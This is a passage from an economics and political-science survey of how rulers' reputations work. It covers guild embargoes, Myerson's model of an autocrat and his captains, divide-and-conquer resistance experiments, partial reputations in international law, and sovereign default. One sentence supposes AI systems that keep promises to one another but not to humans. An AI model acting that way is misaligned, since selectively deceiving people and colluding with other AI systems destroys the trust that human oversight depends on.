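In Greif's account, a merchant's safety depends on how strictly his guild can discipline its other members. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue that a guild could manage without discipline if it demanded compensation. They point out that merchants usually resorted to an embargo only after a ruler had refused to pay for their losses. In 1407, for example, to avert a boycott, the English government negotiated compensation for Hanseatic merchants whom English pirates had robbed.

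Suppose the ruler in the example cheats one merchant and saves 10. The guild announces that nobody will trade until he pays the victim 11.1 next year, a sum worth 10 today. He then gains nothing by cheating. If he has already cheated, he will pay, because refusing would cost him 200 a year.

This changes the choice for a merchant thinking of breaking the boycott. In the original model, nothing the ruler does can end an embargo, so it is hard to see why he would mistreat the few who come. Here he can end it by paying, and he wants to because all 100 merchants would then return. Until then he can safely cheat anyone who comes early, because the guild will not call a boycott for someone who broke one. A merchant who understands this stays at home even if his guild does not threaten him. The same reasoning applies if 62 merchants plan to return together, because the ruler could clear 171 a year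 from them but 200 if he settles.

The compensation in this calculation cancels the ruler's gain, which may be much less than the merchant's loss. Here, the merchant he left unprotected lost goods worth 100, and 11.1 covers about a ninth of that. The guild could ask for the full 100, and the ruler would still do better to pay than to lose the trade. A dispensable merchant can therefore hope to recover his losses, whereas a permanent embargo would punish the ruler without compensating the merchant.

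Von der Fehr and Harbord also question whether the merchant was in as much danger as Greif and his colleagues supposed. The original model assumes that when the ruler stops protecting one merchant in 100, he saves a hundredth of the cost of protection. But much of that cost might depend on the total amount of trade. Since the last merchant adds only 1 to the total, the ruler might save 0.1 by neglecting him, less than the 0.18 he would lose if the merchant left. The merchant's own threat to leave would then protect him, with no need for a guild. This argument does not apply to a merchant whose goods the ruler can take, and von der Fehr and Harbord accept that the original conclusion holds in cases of confiscation such as the one in Tabriz.

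A guild needs to control who belongs to it. In the example, merchants still make a profit when 120 of them come, although total trade falls to 9,600. A guild that protected everyone would therefore attract too many. To keep trade at its peak, it would have to admit only 100 merchants and leave the rest unprotected from the ruler.

The guild's members might prefer to admit fewer merchants. With 62 merchants in the city, each makes 11 a year, and with 100, each makes 8. The guild could not profitably go below 62, because the ruler could then credibly promise to protect outsiders. If it stopped at 62, though, it would protect only as many merchants as would be safe without it, and the other 38 would never get to trade. Von der Fehr and Harbord suggest that a guild might agree to admit more members if the ruler lowered its taxes in return.

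### Guilds as partners of rulers

In *Social Capital and Collusion*, Dessí and Ogilvie (2003) argue that merchant guilds existed mainly to restrict trade. Most guilds were associations of local traders with a monopoly in their own town. Only a minority had members who traded abroad, so the untrustworthiness of foreign rulers can't explain why the rest existed.

They think rulers supported guilds because guilds made it easier to raise taxes. A ruler often could not tell whether trade had been good or bad in a given year, but his tax collector could. Suppose the tax is worth 100 in a good year and 60 in a bad one, and both are equally likely. A collector who reports every year as bad hands over 60 and keeps the other 40 in good years. A guild with enough capital can pay 20 at the start of each year and 60 at the end, so the ruler gets 80 every year, the full average. In return, he lets its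 members exclude competitors and charge monopoly prices.

Greif anticipated part of this objection. He asks why powerful rulers encouraged foreign merchants to form guilds if guilds existed only to take money from rulers. He adds that a cartel would be expected to reduce trade, but trade grew after rulers made agreements with merchants. Genoa's trade with North Africa, for example, never exceeded 500 lire a year before 1160, and it more than doubled after an agreement in 1161. This example does little to establish that guilds made the difference, because Greif attributes the agreement's success to a political alliance between Genoa and the North African ruler. Dessí and Ogilvie give a plausible reason why rulers cooperated, which is that guilds paid them. A foreign guild also gave a ruler someone else to bargain with when the local guild asked for too much.

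The two sides also disagree about whether boycotts worked. Most large trading centres had half a dozen or more rival foreign guilds. When the Pisans boycotted Sicily in 1137 because its ruler had confiscated goods, the Genoese and Venetians went on trading there. Some merchants also broke the embargo of Bruges in 1358, which Greif counts as a success. In the longer version of their paper, Dessí and Ogilvie report that merchants from some Hansa towns smuggled goods in, and that the Flemish rulers later gave extensive privileges to the merchants of Kampen and Nuremberg, the main embargo-breakers. Those rewards gave merchants a reason to break the next embargo. But Flanders suffered economically, and Dessí and Ogilvie accept that a large guild could do damage on its own if its members' goods had no close substitute. Norway, for example, depended on German grain.

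They also point to cases in which merchants relied on force. After the ruler of Ceuta confiscated Genoese goods in 1231, the Genoese fleet attacked him. Greif accepts that such attacks happened but thinks they were seldom practical, because fortifications gave defenders the advantage. A merchant whom a fleet protects needs a home government that is willing to fight, but he doesn't need to be valuable to the ruler or to have colleagues who will give up their own trade for him.

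Guilds could also put outsiders at risk. Dessí and Ogilvie list violent clashes between rival guilds from Constantinople to Acre, and attacks on foreigners by local merchants who wanted to keep a trade to themselves. A merchant with no guild might therefore be in danger from guilds as well as from the ruler.

Dessí and Piccolo (2015), in *Merchant Guilds, Taxation and Social Capital*, treat the two theories as complementary. In their account, local guilds arose because they could police a monopoly and pay the ruler for it. Guilds that were good at making their members act together could then organise embargoes abroad. A member who broke an embargo stood to lose his share of the monopoly at home. A guild that began as a cartel could therefore protect even a merchant whom a foreign ruler could easily have done without.

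An organisation of merchants would protect only its own members, and rulers had ways of keeping merchants divided. Between the eleventh and fourteenth centuries, the rulers of Constantinople gave tax reductions to the merchants of eight cities and regions, with Venice receiving the largest and Ragusa the smallest. The Venetians would have risked losing their advantage by joining a boycott on behalf of merchants from Ragusa.

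## How a ruler can cheat supporters one at a time

Unlike merchants, who can take their goods to another city if they distrust a ruler, the people who help a man seize power must fight for him before he has anything to give them. He will promise them land and offices while he needs them. Once he has won, each supporter alone is worth little to him, like the hundredth merchant in the guild model, and he will be tempted to break his promise. Myerson (2008) asks in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* how such a leader could get anyone to believe him.

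### The price of a captain

In Myerson's model, whoever rules an island collects R a year in taxes and rents, and must occasionally fight a challenger. Each side brings captains to the battle. A leader with n captains beats a rival with m captains with probability

p = n^s / (n^s + m^s)

where s measures how much numbers matter. In Myerson's numerical example, s is 1.5, so a force twice as large as its rival wins about 74 percent of the time. Revenue is 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and everyone discounts future income at 5 percent a year. Fighting a battle costs a captain 5.

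The captain bears that cost before the battle and gets his reward only if his leader wins. If the two forces are equal he has an even chance, so the reward has to be worth 10 to him. An income of 1 a year that lasts until the next challenger arrives is worth 4, so the leader must promise him 2.5 a year. In general the promise must be at least

y = c(r + λ) / p

where c is the cost of fighting, r is the discount rate and λ is the average number of challengers a year. A leader with more captains is likelier to win, and can therefore pay each of them less.

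Suppose every contender has 30 captains. The winner owes them 75 a year in total and keeps 15 for himself.

### Captains who cannot compare notes

Myerson calls a leader absolute if nobody except the victim responds when he breaks a promise. A captain he has cheated will not fight for him again, but the others hear nothing and go on serving for 2.5 a year. The present value of the throne to the leader is then

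(R − ny) / (r + λ − λp)

and in the example it rises with every captain he stops paying.

| Captains he still pays | Chance of beating the next challenger | Income he keeps per year | Value of the throne to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 15.0 | 100 |
| 29 | 49% | 17.5 | 115 |
| 20 | 35% | 40.0 | 223 |
| 10 | 16% | 65.0 | 299 |
| 0 | 0% | 90.0 | 360 |

The ruler does best if he cheats all the captains who support him and keeps all the revenue until the next challenger removes him. Captains who can foresee this never join him.

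An absolute leader can still recruit a small force if his rivals are weak. Suppose they have 10 captains each and he has 12. He needs to promise each captain only 2.2 a year, which leaves him about 64. The throne is then worth 466 to him. If he cheats one captain, its value falls to 461, and if he cheats all 12, it falls to 360. He pays them because he would lose a lot if he were beaten. With 30 captains, he would have promised away so much of the revenue that keeping power would hardly be worth the expense.

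Myerson proves that an absolute leader would always be better off with more captains than he can credibly keep. A larger force would fight for less pay per man. But the captains cannot count one another, so they have no reason to believe he has kept the larger force.

### A court that can bring him down

The model's remedy is to let the captains meet. At a royal court, they learn how the leader has treated each of them, and even one captain's unexplained absence can alert the rest. If any complaint leads them all to expect that the leader will pay nobody, they stop supporting him.

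Whether the leader keeps his promises depends heavily on how quickly cheating hurts him. In what Myerson calls a weak court, the captains he has cheated stay at home when the next challenger arrives. Until then he has the whole revenue, worth R / (r + λ), or 360, so he keeps his promises only if the throne is worth at least 360 to him when he does. With 30 captains it is worth 100, so he would cheat everyone. In a strong court, the captains' loss of confidence brings on a challenge at once and he loses everything, so he keeps his promises as long as the throne is worth anything to him.

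| Kind of leader | What follows if he cheats one captain | Condition for keeping his promises | Largest rival force against which he can recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only the victim withdraws | He gains nothing by cheating any number of them | 12 |
| With a weak court | Everyone withdraws at the next challenge | Value of the throne ≥ R / (r + λ) | 16 |
| With a strong court | He falls immediately | Value of the throne ≥ 0 | 38 |

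The court does not need an investigator to tell whether a captain's complaint is true. A captain in good standing expects rewards worth 10 and would lose them if the leader fell, so he has no reason to invent a grievance. A captain the leader has stopped paying has nothing to lose by complaining.

Unlike a merchant guild, the captains' group does not need to discipline its members, because a captain gains nothing by staying loyal when the others desert. Alone against 30, he has a 0.6 percent chance of winning, and he would want about 207 a year to take that risk, more than twice the island's revenue. The breach makes each captain expect the others to desert, so he deserts too, whatever he thinks of the leader's character.

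Myerson then lets each leader renegotiate the size of his following before every battle. An outcome survives this if a leader who expects rivals with m captains finds that m is also the best number for him. For values of s below 2, that number is

m = Rs / [c(4r + 2λ + sλ)]

which is 30 in the example, with 83 percent of the revenue going to the captains. An absolute leader can recruit nobody against rivals of that size, and neither can one with a weak court. This remains true as long as s is above about 0.76, which means that a force twice as large as its rival wins at least 63 percent of the time. Where leaders compete for power in this way, the only ones who can raise an army are those whose own supporters could overthrow them.

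After winning, a leader with 30 captains would rather have about 23. He could do without each of the other seven, but the strong court protects them.

### Who belongs to the court

Myerson mentions Ivan the Terrible and Stalin as rulers who terrorised their own courtiers. He suggests that a tyrant can stop his followers from acting together by making them suspect one another, which makes him an absolute leader again. But then the people who helped him to power must have misjudged him, since nobody would knowingly have fought for such a man. Myerson accepts this and treats these regimes as exceptions, which is awkward for a theory in which supporters foresee how their leader will behave.

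A council that meets regularly may also lack the power to remove the ruler. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions bind a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, and with it the means to overthrow him. In her model, leaders who come to power weak tend to accept such constraints. A council without those means would be at best a weak court in Myerson's terms.

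Even when a court is strong, the leader can cheat anyone the courtiers consider an outsider and lose no support. But the courtiers could treat a breach of the constitution as if the leader had cheated one of them, and Myerson thinks formal constitutions get much of their force this way. Courtiers also have to watch whom the leader recruits, because if he could always replace his old supporters with new ones, he would have no reason to pay the old ones.

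If the courtiers insist on equal shares, they have a reason to limit their number. In the example, an oligarchy of equals settles at 18 members, compared with 30 captains under a monarch, so fewer people in the oligarchy have a claim that anyone will defend.

### Why the group he spares may stand aside

A captain who learns that the leader has cheated a colleague gains nothing from the cheating, but a ruler can share what he takes from one group of subjects with another. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens whose interests differ. In its game, a sovereign can transgress against either of two groups, for example by confiscating its property, and he succeeds unless both groups resist.

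Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, use a version with the following payoffs.

| What happens | Sovereign | Group he robs | Group he spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| He robs nobody | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| He robs one group and neither resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Only the victim resists | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Only the spared group resists | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

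The victim loses 6, half of which is destroyed. The sovereign keeps 2 of the remaining 3 and gives 1 to the group he spares. That group gets 9 if it stands aside and 7 or 8 if it resists, depending on what the victim does. If it cares only about its own payoff, it therefore stands aside, and the victim, expecting this, does not resist either. The spared group would stand aside even without the bribe, because it would have 8 if it did nothing and only 7 after a successful revolt.

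Everyone in this game sees exactly what the sovereign has done. The spared group may well conclude that he would rob it too if that suited him. But unlike Cole and Kehoe's workers, it can't protect itself just by leaving. It can only join a revolt, which requires a sacrifice and succeeds only if the victim also takes part. So the group may still be unwilling to act even if it distrusts him.

Suppose instead that the sovereign robs both groups. If they submit, he gets 12 and they get 2 each, but if both resist, they get 7 each. Neither wants to resist alone, but each will resist if it expects the other to. The sovereign avoids the danger of joint resistance by robbing one group at a time.

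### A line that both groups will defend

If the same people play the game every year, the two groups can agree to help each other against any transgression, and to never resist again if either group fails to help. After such a failure, the sovereign would rob both groups every year. Cason and Mui state that this agreement deters him if the discount factor is above one quarter.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the spared group's choice looks like this:

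- If it resists and the sovereign behaves well from then on, it gets 7 now and 8 a year afterwards, with a present value of 79.
- If it stands aside and the sovereign then robs both groups every year, it gets 9 now and 2 a year afterwards, worth 27.
- If it stands aside and the sovereign goes on robbing only the other group, it gets 9 every year, worth 90.

So patience alone does not make the spared group help. If it expects to remain the favourite, it does better by not helping the victim (90) than by helping (79). Cason and Mui note that permanent robbery of one group is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. The agreement works by making the group expect 27 instead of 90 if it does not help. The threat is believable because, once mutual help has broken down, anyone who resists alone ends up worse off.

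Both groups must also recognise the same acts as transgressions. Suppose a king revokes the charters of some towns and leaves others alone, as English kings did in the 1680s. If the favoured towns think he is lawfully punishing disloyalty, they won't think they have failed anybody by doing nothing, and may still expect help when he revokes their own charters. The towns that lost their charters will think the others failed them. Such disagreement is less likely if everyone knows the rule in advance and knows that the others know it. This doesn't change what anyone gains or loses from a single revolt, but it lets each group know when the other will expect help. The rule is then self-enforcing in Weingast's sense, because the sovereign does better by respecting it.

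Dragu and Polborn (2021) apply similar reasoning to the officials a government asks to carry out abuses. Well-known human rights laws can coordinate these officials' expectations of one another, so publicising such laws may restrain a government.

A sovereign can try to break up the agreement by punishing anyone who helps the victim. If the spared group resists this year, he can make it next year's victim and offer the bribe to the group it has just defended. Even people who dislike seeing others robbed may then hesitate to help, because they can't be sure that the victim would defend them in return.

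### Resistance in the laboratory

Cason and Mui tested this with 522 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. They gave each student a fixed role, as either a leader or one of the two responders, and described the choices in neutral terms, without mentioning robbery or resistance. Most sessions lasted about 50 periods and used the payoffs above, converted into cash. Some students met new partners every period. Others stayed in the same group of three for 50 periods, for eight, or until the roll of an eight-sided die ended the group, with a one in eight chance on each roll. In half of these arrangements, the responders could also send each other a private, nonbinding message before acting, saying whether they intended to resist.

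The table gives average results after the first 20 periods.

| Grouping | Leader transgresses, no messages | Leader transgresses, with messages | Both resist, no messages | Both resist, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners each period | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Same group for 50 periods | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |
| Same group for 8 periods | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
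| Group ends by die roll | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |

The columns on resistance cover only periods in which the leader picked a single victim. Without messages, repetition reduced transgression only modestly. When a die roll ended the groups, the arrangement closest to an indefinite relationship, transgression was not significantly less common than among strangers. Messages reduced transgression under every arrangement, though the evidence is weaker for the eight-period groups.

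Sessions varied widely around these averages. In the 50-period groups without messages, leaders transgressed 41 percent of the time in one session and 99 percent in another. Such variation is to be expected in a game with several equilibria, where groups can settle into different habits.

Victims resisted roughly 30 to 60 percent of the time and spared players roughly 10 to 30 percent. That is more than pure self-interest would predict among strangers, where a spared player should never resist, but it was seldom enough to help the victim. When leaders tried to rob both responders, the responders together defeated 69 percent of the attempts in the first ten periods, and leaders soon almost entirely stopped trying. The students could evidently resist together, and did so far more readily when both had been robbed.

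Across about 2,300 transgressions against one responder, the victim sent a message promising to resist in 73 percent of cases, and the spared player did so in 32 percent. The two almost never resisted together unless the spared player had promised to, whatever the victim had said. When both promised to resist, both followed through in 48 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the grouping.

Free conversation worked better than a bare statement of intent. *Rich communication, social motivations, and coordinated resistance against divide-and-conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) reports that it raised the rate of successful joint resistance from 15 to 58 percent. Because real political actors are often groups, Cason and Mui also replaced each player with a group that had to decide together (*Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, 2015). Rates of resistance and transgression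 were the same as for individuals. Participants in the main experiment typically earned only 25 to 40 US dollars, or 30 to 60 Australian dollars, and risked nothing worse than a smaller payment. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a king's subjects would defend one another against him.

One reason spared players held back was the risk of retaliation. In the eight-period groups where transgression became the norm, 22 leaders met resistance from a spared player in the first period, and 18 of them made that player the next victim. Cason and Mui therefore ran another set of sessions in which they shuffled the responders' labels every period, so that a leader could not tell who had resisted him. After the first 20 periods, spared players resisted 30.2 percent of transgressions in these sessions, compared with 12.8 percent when the leader could identify them. The rate of joint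 resistance was also higher, at 24.8 percent compared with 8.4 percent.

Leaders could also exploit the responders' messages if they could read them. In an earlier experiment without repeated play, messages raised the share of periods without any transgression from 7 percent to between 25 and 37 percent (Cason and Mui 2007, *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*). When leaders could see the messages, the responders wrote different ones, and the leaders used them to decide whom to rob.

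## The view that reputations are separate

The spared players in Cason and Mui's experiments watched a leader rob someone else and usually did nothing. The Italians and Spaniards in Bruges went on trading while the city broke its agreement with the Germans. Fear of acting alone, or the lack of an organisation, could explain both. But bystanders may also carry on because they don't think they can judge from the breach how the ruler will treat them. Several scholars think this is the usual case. In their view, a ruler has partial reputations rather than a general one, and his conduct in one kind of dealing affects only his reputation in that kind.

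### A reputation for each kind of agreement

In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, Downs and Jones (2002) start from the fact that the same state keeps some agreements much more reliably than others. When they wrote, the United States had paid its bills to NATO but was behind on its dues to the United Nations. Officials at each organisation knew about both records, but planned according to how the United States treated their own organisation. Downs and Jones argue that if a state's reliability came from a basic character trait, it should keep all its agreements about equally well.

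They explain the differences by changes in the burden of keeping an agreement. A recession, for example, may make free trade politically difficult without affecting a treaty on pesticides. A state breaks an agreement when the burden of keeping it exceeds what the agreement is worth to that state. Other states should therefore revise their expectations only for agreements that are exposed to similar changes in burden and that the offender values no more than the one it broke.

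Suppose a king has three trade treaties, worth 50, 60 and 90 to him. In any year all three cost the same to keep, and that cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If he breaks the treaty worth 60, the cost must be above 60, so he will break the one worth 50 as well. The partner whose treaty is worth 90 can still expect him to keep it three times out of four. But the chance that he will break it has risen from 10 to 25 percent, so Downs and Jones go a little too far in saying that only partners whose treaties are worth the same or less learn something from the breach.

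Their argument implies that reputation gives a dispensable counterpart very little protection. The king values his dealings with such a counterpart less than almost any others. If he breaks a promise to it, the people who learn most from this are others he could do without, so he loses almost nothing if they leave. In the condition g ≤ s × V, the value of his other dealings (V) may be large, but the share he would lose (s) is close to zero. Downs and Jones reach the same conclusion about small states, and find it "disconcerting" that reputation gives most protection to those who need it least.

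Downs and Jones apply this view to an incident in which a few Haitian security men stopped American troops on a UN mission from landing. An American official called it a blow to his country's credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that anyone thought of phoning Germany to confirm that the United States would still defend it, because the Germans would never have supposed that the Americans valued the two commitments equally.

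States do sometimes retaliate in one area for a breach in another, as when they imposed sanctions on Iraq for obstructing weapons inspections. Downs and Jones regard this as coercion. A state that distrusts another will cut back the dealings in which it could be hurt most, whereas a state that wants to punish will choose the dealings that matter most to the offender. The United States threatened to oppose China's entry to the World Trade Organization over human rights, but did not threaten to keep it out of environmental or arms agreements.

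Downs and Jones make an exception for new states and for governments that break sharply with the past. Observers have little else by which to judge them, so a single breach may affect everything observers expect. Alan García had only just become president of Peru when he limited its debt payments, so both views would predict the alarm among investors that Cole and Kehoe describe.

### Guzman and Brewster on how far a breach carries

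In 2005 the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner cited Downs and Jones as one reason to doubt that reputation makes states keep multilateral treaties. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, replied that a state with a bad reputation in environmental matters can still have a good one in trade to lose. His argument supports the view that reputation matters within each area, but it doesn't help a banker who is relying on the king's workers to react.

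In Guzman's own model, a state's reputation changes when it does something observers didn't expect. They expect a state with a good reputation to keep a promise as long as this costs it no more than some amount, and a state with a bad reputation to do so only up to a smaller amount. Suppose these amounts are 120 and 40, and the king could gain 100 by defaulting. If he has a good reputation, observers expect him to pay, and he loses reputation if he doesn't. If he has a bad one, they expect him to default and learn nothing when he does, but he can improve his reputation by paying. A king with a bad reputation may therefore have a reason to repay bankers he no longer needs, if he has profitable dealings ahead that require people to trust him.

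By 2008 Guzman was arguing that a breach also affects other areas, like ripples that weaken as they spread across a lake. *The limits of reputation on compliance* (Brewster, 2009) summarises his reasoning as being that a state which breaks an obligation probably cares less about the future than others had thought, which would concern everyone who deals with it. But this inference fails when the state will never need the other party again. Patience gives a king no reason to repay bankers he will never need again, so his default reveals nothing about how patient he is unless it would harm him elsewhere.

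Brewster objects that a breach may reflect a change of policy. If voters elect a Green Party government, it may break a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules but keep environmental treaties better than its predecessor did. Breaking the trade agreement would then make others trust it more on environmental treaties.

She also points out that governments decide whether to keep a promise but don't bear all the damage to the state's reputation. A government that expects to lose office in two years counts only two years of benefits. At 30 a year and a discount factor of 0.9, these are worth 51, so it would default on a debt of 100 even if everyone else then abandoned the country. Its successor may also repair the damage easily if observers blame the previous government.

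Even observers who think worse of a state may have reason to keep dealing with it. Brewster gives the example of climate treaties, whose members would harm themselves by excluding a country that missed its emissions targets. She adds that governments with the worst human rights records still regularly receive invitations to join new human rights treaties.

### A ruler who cheats only one group

Cole and Kehoe conceded that a default might not alarm workers if a ruler could be trustworthy towards them alone. What workers would learn from the default depends on how likely they think such a ruler is.

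Suppose a king has made promises to his own merchants and to foreign bankers. The merchants think he is one of three types. An honest king keeps every promise. A selective king keeps every promise to his own merchants and breaks every promise to foreigners. An opportunist keeps half of his promises to either group. If the merchants put the chances of these types at 30, 30 and 40 percent, the probability that he will keep his next promise to them is

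0.30 + 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80.

The king then repudiates his debt to the bankers, so he cannot be honest. A selective king was certain to default and an opportunist had an even chance of defaulting, which leaves a weight of 0.30 on selective and 0.20 on opportunist. He is therefore selective with probability 0.60 and an opportunist with probability 0.40. The merchants now expect him to keep his promise to them with probability 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5, which is still 0.80.

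The next table keeps the chance of an opportunist at 40 percent and varies the other two.

| Chance he is honest | Chance he is selective | Merchants' trust before the default | Merchants' trust after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 80% | 67% |
| 40% | 20% | 80% | 75% |
| 30% | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 50% | 80% | 86% |

The top row corresponds to Cole and Kehoe's assumption that no ruler is selective. A 10 percent chance that the king is selective reduces the loss of trust from 30 points to 13. In the bottom row, as with Brewster's Green Party, the merchants trust the king more after the default, because defaulting is more typical of a selective king than of an opportunist.

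All of this assumes that merchants know whether a selective king would treat them as foreigners. A merchant born abroad might think there is a 10 percent chance that the king would treat him as one. With the original figures of 30, 30 and 40 percent, his trust is 77 percent before the default and 74 percent after it. If he thinks the chance is 50 percent, his trust falls from 65 percent to 50. In this example the loss is always 30 points multiplied by his doubt, so a small doubt restores a small part of the spillover. Even a small loss may change what he does. If he trades only when he is at least 75 percent confident, the merchant with a 10 percent doubt trades before the default and stops after it.

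The merchant's doubt can also grow if the king goes on to cheat a native banker. The king may cheat only lenders, or he may cheat anyone he doesn't need, in which case a useful merchant is safe only while he remains useful. The same uncertainty would matter if AI systems kept their promises to one another but not to humans.

### Circumstances, wishes and present interests

In *Reputation and international politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer argued that observers are much less even-handed in drawing conclusions from evidence than the accounts above suggest. He studied a series of crises before the First World War to see whether deterrence theory or social psychology better explained how reputations form. He concluded that a reputation for resolve, meaning willingness to risk war, was not worth fighting for.

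In Mercer's theory, observers attribute a state's behavior to its character when they dislike the behavior, and to its circumstances when they welcome it. When a state backs down, its adversary is pleased and assumes that circumstances left the state little choice, so it doesn't expect the state to back down next time. A state that stands firm can get a reputation for resolve, because its adversary dislikes what it did.

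Mercer wrote about resolve, but his reasoning also implies that the victim of a broken promise will decide the ruler is dishonest, while anyone who gained from the breach will look for a way to excuse it. In Cason and Mui's game, the spared group gets a share of the proceeds, so it may conclude that the victims provoked the leader and that it has nothing to worry about. Likewise, a bank that wins business when the king defaults on its competitor may be the last to see the default as a warning.

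Daryl Press argued in 2005 that leaders judge an opponent's credibility by its present power and the interests it has at stake. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) summarises his case studies of European politics in the 1930s and of US-Soviet relations. Press found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers predicted their opponents' actions from whether those opponents had backed down before. On this view, a banker would consider what the king could gain by cheating him now, and would give little weight to how the king had treated somebody else.

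But people can't observe a ruler's interests directly, and *Revisiting Reputation* objects that they infer those interests partly from his past actions. A leader may conclude from one crisis that his opponent cares little about some issue, then remember the conclusion and never mention the crisis again. The records of a later crisis would show him discussing his opponent's interests, even though he had inferred them from the earlier crisis.

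Past conduct may also matter most before a crisis begins. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister thought that Britain always negotiated and would not use force. He based this on Suez in 1956 and on Rhodesia. *Revisiting Reputation* points out that a historian who looked only at the period between the invasion and the arrival of the British fleet would find no direct evidence of this reasoning. The example is also hard for Mercer to explain, since Argentina welcomed Britain's earlier retreats and still drew a lesson from them. It fits the idea of partial reputations better, because the lesson concerned British conduct over colonies.

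The statistical results in *Revisiting Reputation* also suggest that reputations are partly separate. States that had backed down were more likely to face new disputes, including with states that had only watched, but the evidence for an effect across different issues was weaker. Studies of alliances are closer to the question of promise-keeping because they examine whether a state that abandons one ally loses others.

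Mercer's account of psychology also has critics who agree with him that fighting for a reputation is futile. *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* examines how militant Islamists saw American and Soviet interventions in the Muslim world from the 1980s onwards. It challenges his claim that observers don't give a state a reputation for irresolution when they welcome its conduct. It also argues that observers' biases prevent a state from gaining a reputation for resolve even when it stands firm.

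### Defaults that lenders excuse

Lenders do not always hold a default against a government. In 1988 the economists Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck analysed sovereign debt as a claim whose repayment depends on circumstances. They called a default excusable when lenders accept it as the result of bad circumstances and do not treat it as evidence of bad faith.

The reasoning is easiest to see in the price of a loan. Tomz and Wright (2013), in *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default*, set out a standard model in which competing lenders will pay

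q = (1 − π) / (1 + r)

for a promise of 1 next year, where π is the probability of default and r is the rate of interest they could get elsewhere. If the harvest fails one year in five, the king can't pay in those years, and r is 10 percent, then q is 0.727. To borrow 100 he must promise 137.5. His lenders receive 137.5 in four years out of five, an average of 110, which is what they would have earned on a safe loan. When the harvest fails and he pays nothing, they have already charged him for it. They have reason to think worse of him only if he refuses to pay after a good harvest.

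In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz proposed that lenders judge a government's conduct by its type and by the economic conditions it faces. They revise their opinion when it does something they would not have expected from a government of that type. Suppose lenders think there is a 10 percent chance that a government pays in all conditions, an 80 percent chance that it pays only in good times, and a 10 percent chance that it never pays. They therefore see a 90 percent chance that it will pay in good times. A default in a slump lowers that chance only to 89 percent, while a default in a boom lowers it to zero.

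Third parties can also consider whether the ruler was able to pay. If a king misses a payment to his bankers after a harvest fails, workers who know about the harvest have little reason to fear for their wages in normal years. A ruler can exploit this by waiting for a bad year to drop the creditors he no longer needs. He is easier to catch if he defaults selectively, paying some creditors in full and others nothing, because the full payments show that he had money.

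It is hard to decide which defaults to excuse. Downs and Jones warn against treating a breach as unintentional just because it coincides with a temporary shock, since governments can exploit such leniency. A state accused of breaking international rules also defends itself, according to Morse and Pratt (2019), first by denying the charge or presenting the breach as an accident, then by trying to persuade its audience that it won't happen again. They illustrate this with accusations of torture against Sweden and Israel.

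Hardship does not explain every default. Gill's *Rethinking sovereign default* cites a finding by Tomz and Mark Wright that a notable proportion of defaults happened when economic conditions should have allowed governments to pay. Gill also reports that creditors have disagreed about even the clearest refusals to pay, such as those by Soviet Russia in 1918 and Ecuador in 2008. A government that defaults may therefore lose the trust of some lenders but not others.

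### Refusing one to discourage the rest

A ruler may sometimes break a promise to protect a reputation. Barbara Walter's 2009 work on separatist conflicts concerns governments facing many groups that might demand self-rule. Such a government may refuse the first group, even if that means war, to deter the others.

Suppose a government would lose 15 by giving a region autonomy and 40 by fighting it. If only one region could ever demand autonomy, the government would give in. If ten could, refusing the first would lose the government an extra 25, but each later demand that the refusal prevented would save it 15. It would gain overall if it discouraged two of the other nine. With only two regions, it could save at most 15, so it would again give in.

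Now suppose the government had promised the first region autonomy and has since become strong enough to take it back. Other regions may ask for the same terms if the government keeps its promise, but some of them may decide that asking is pointless if it doesn't. So even if the first region's future cooperation is worth nothing to the government, the effect on other regions gives it a reason to break the promise.

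Guzman accepts that states care about a reputation for toughness as well as for keeping their word, but says that they still have an incentive to keep their word. The same act can help one reputation and harm the other. The other regions now know that the government is willing to fight and that its promises of autonomy are unreliable. They may be slower to rebel, but if one does, the government will find it harder to end the war by offering terms.

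Walter's argument also partly conflicts with the other three, because it works only if the remaining regions generalise from how the government treated the first. If they considered only present power and interests, as the leaders in Press's case studies did, the government would gain nothing by making an example of anyone.

### Predictions for creditors, allies and subjects

The two views disagree most about parties that the ruler values more than his victim or deals with differently. Both can explain why one minor lender becomes afraid when the ruler cheats another.

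| Breach | If the ruler has one reputation | If he has separate reputations |
|---|---|---|
| He repudiates a debt he could pay | Other lenders, investors and allies all trust him less | Lenders of similar or lower value to him trust him less; allies and workers do not react unless the same pressures affect his promises to them |
| He abandons a minor ally | All his allies doubt him, and so do his lenders | Other minor allies doubt him; those he plainly values more do not, and lenders ignore it |
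| He cheats one group of subjects | Other subjects and foreign investors protect themselves | Only people who think he may put them in the same group protect themselves |
| He fails to pay after a disaster | Little changes if everyone can see that he had no choice | Little changes, even among other lenders |

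## Whether lenders and investors react when someone else is not paid

Loans are a good place to test whether a government has one reputation or several, because lenders keep records and set interest rates partly by how much they trust the borrower. But governments often default when their economies are in trouble, and a recession gives investors a reason to withdraw money even from an honest government.

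### Philip II and the Genoese

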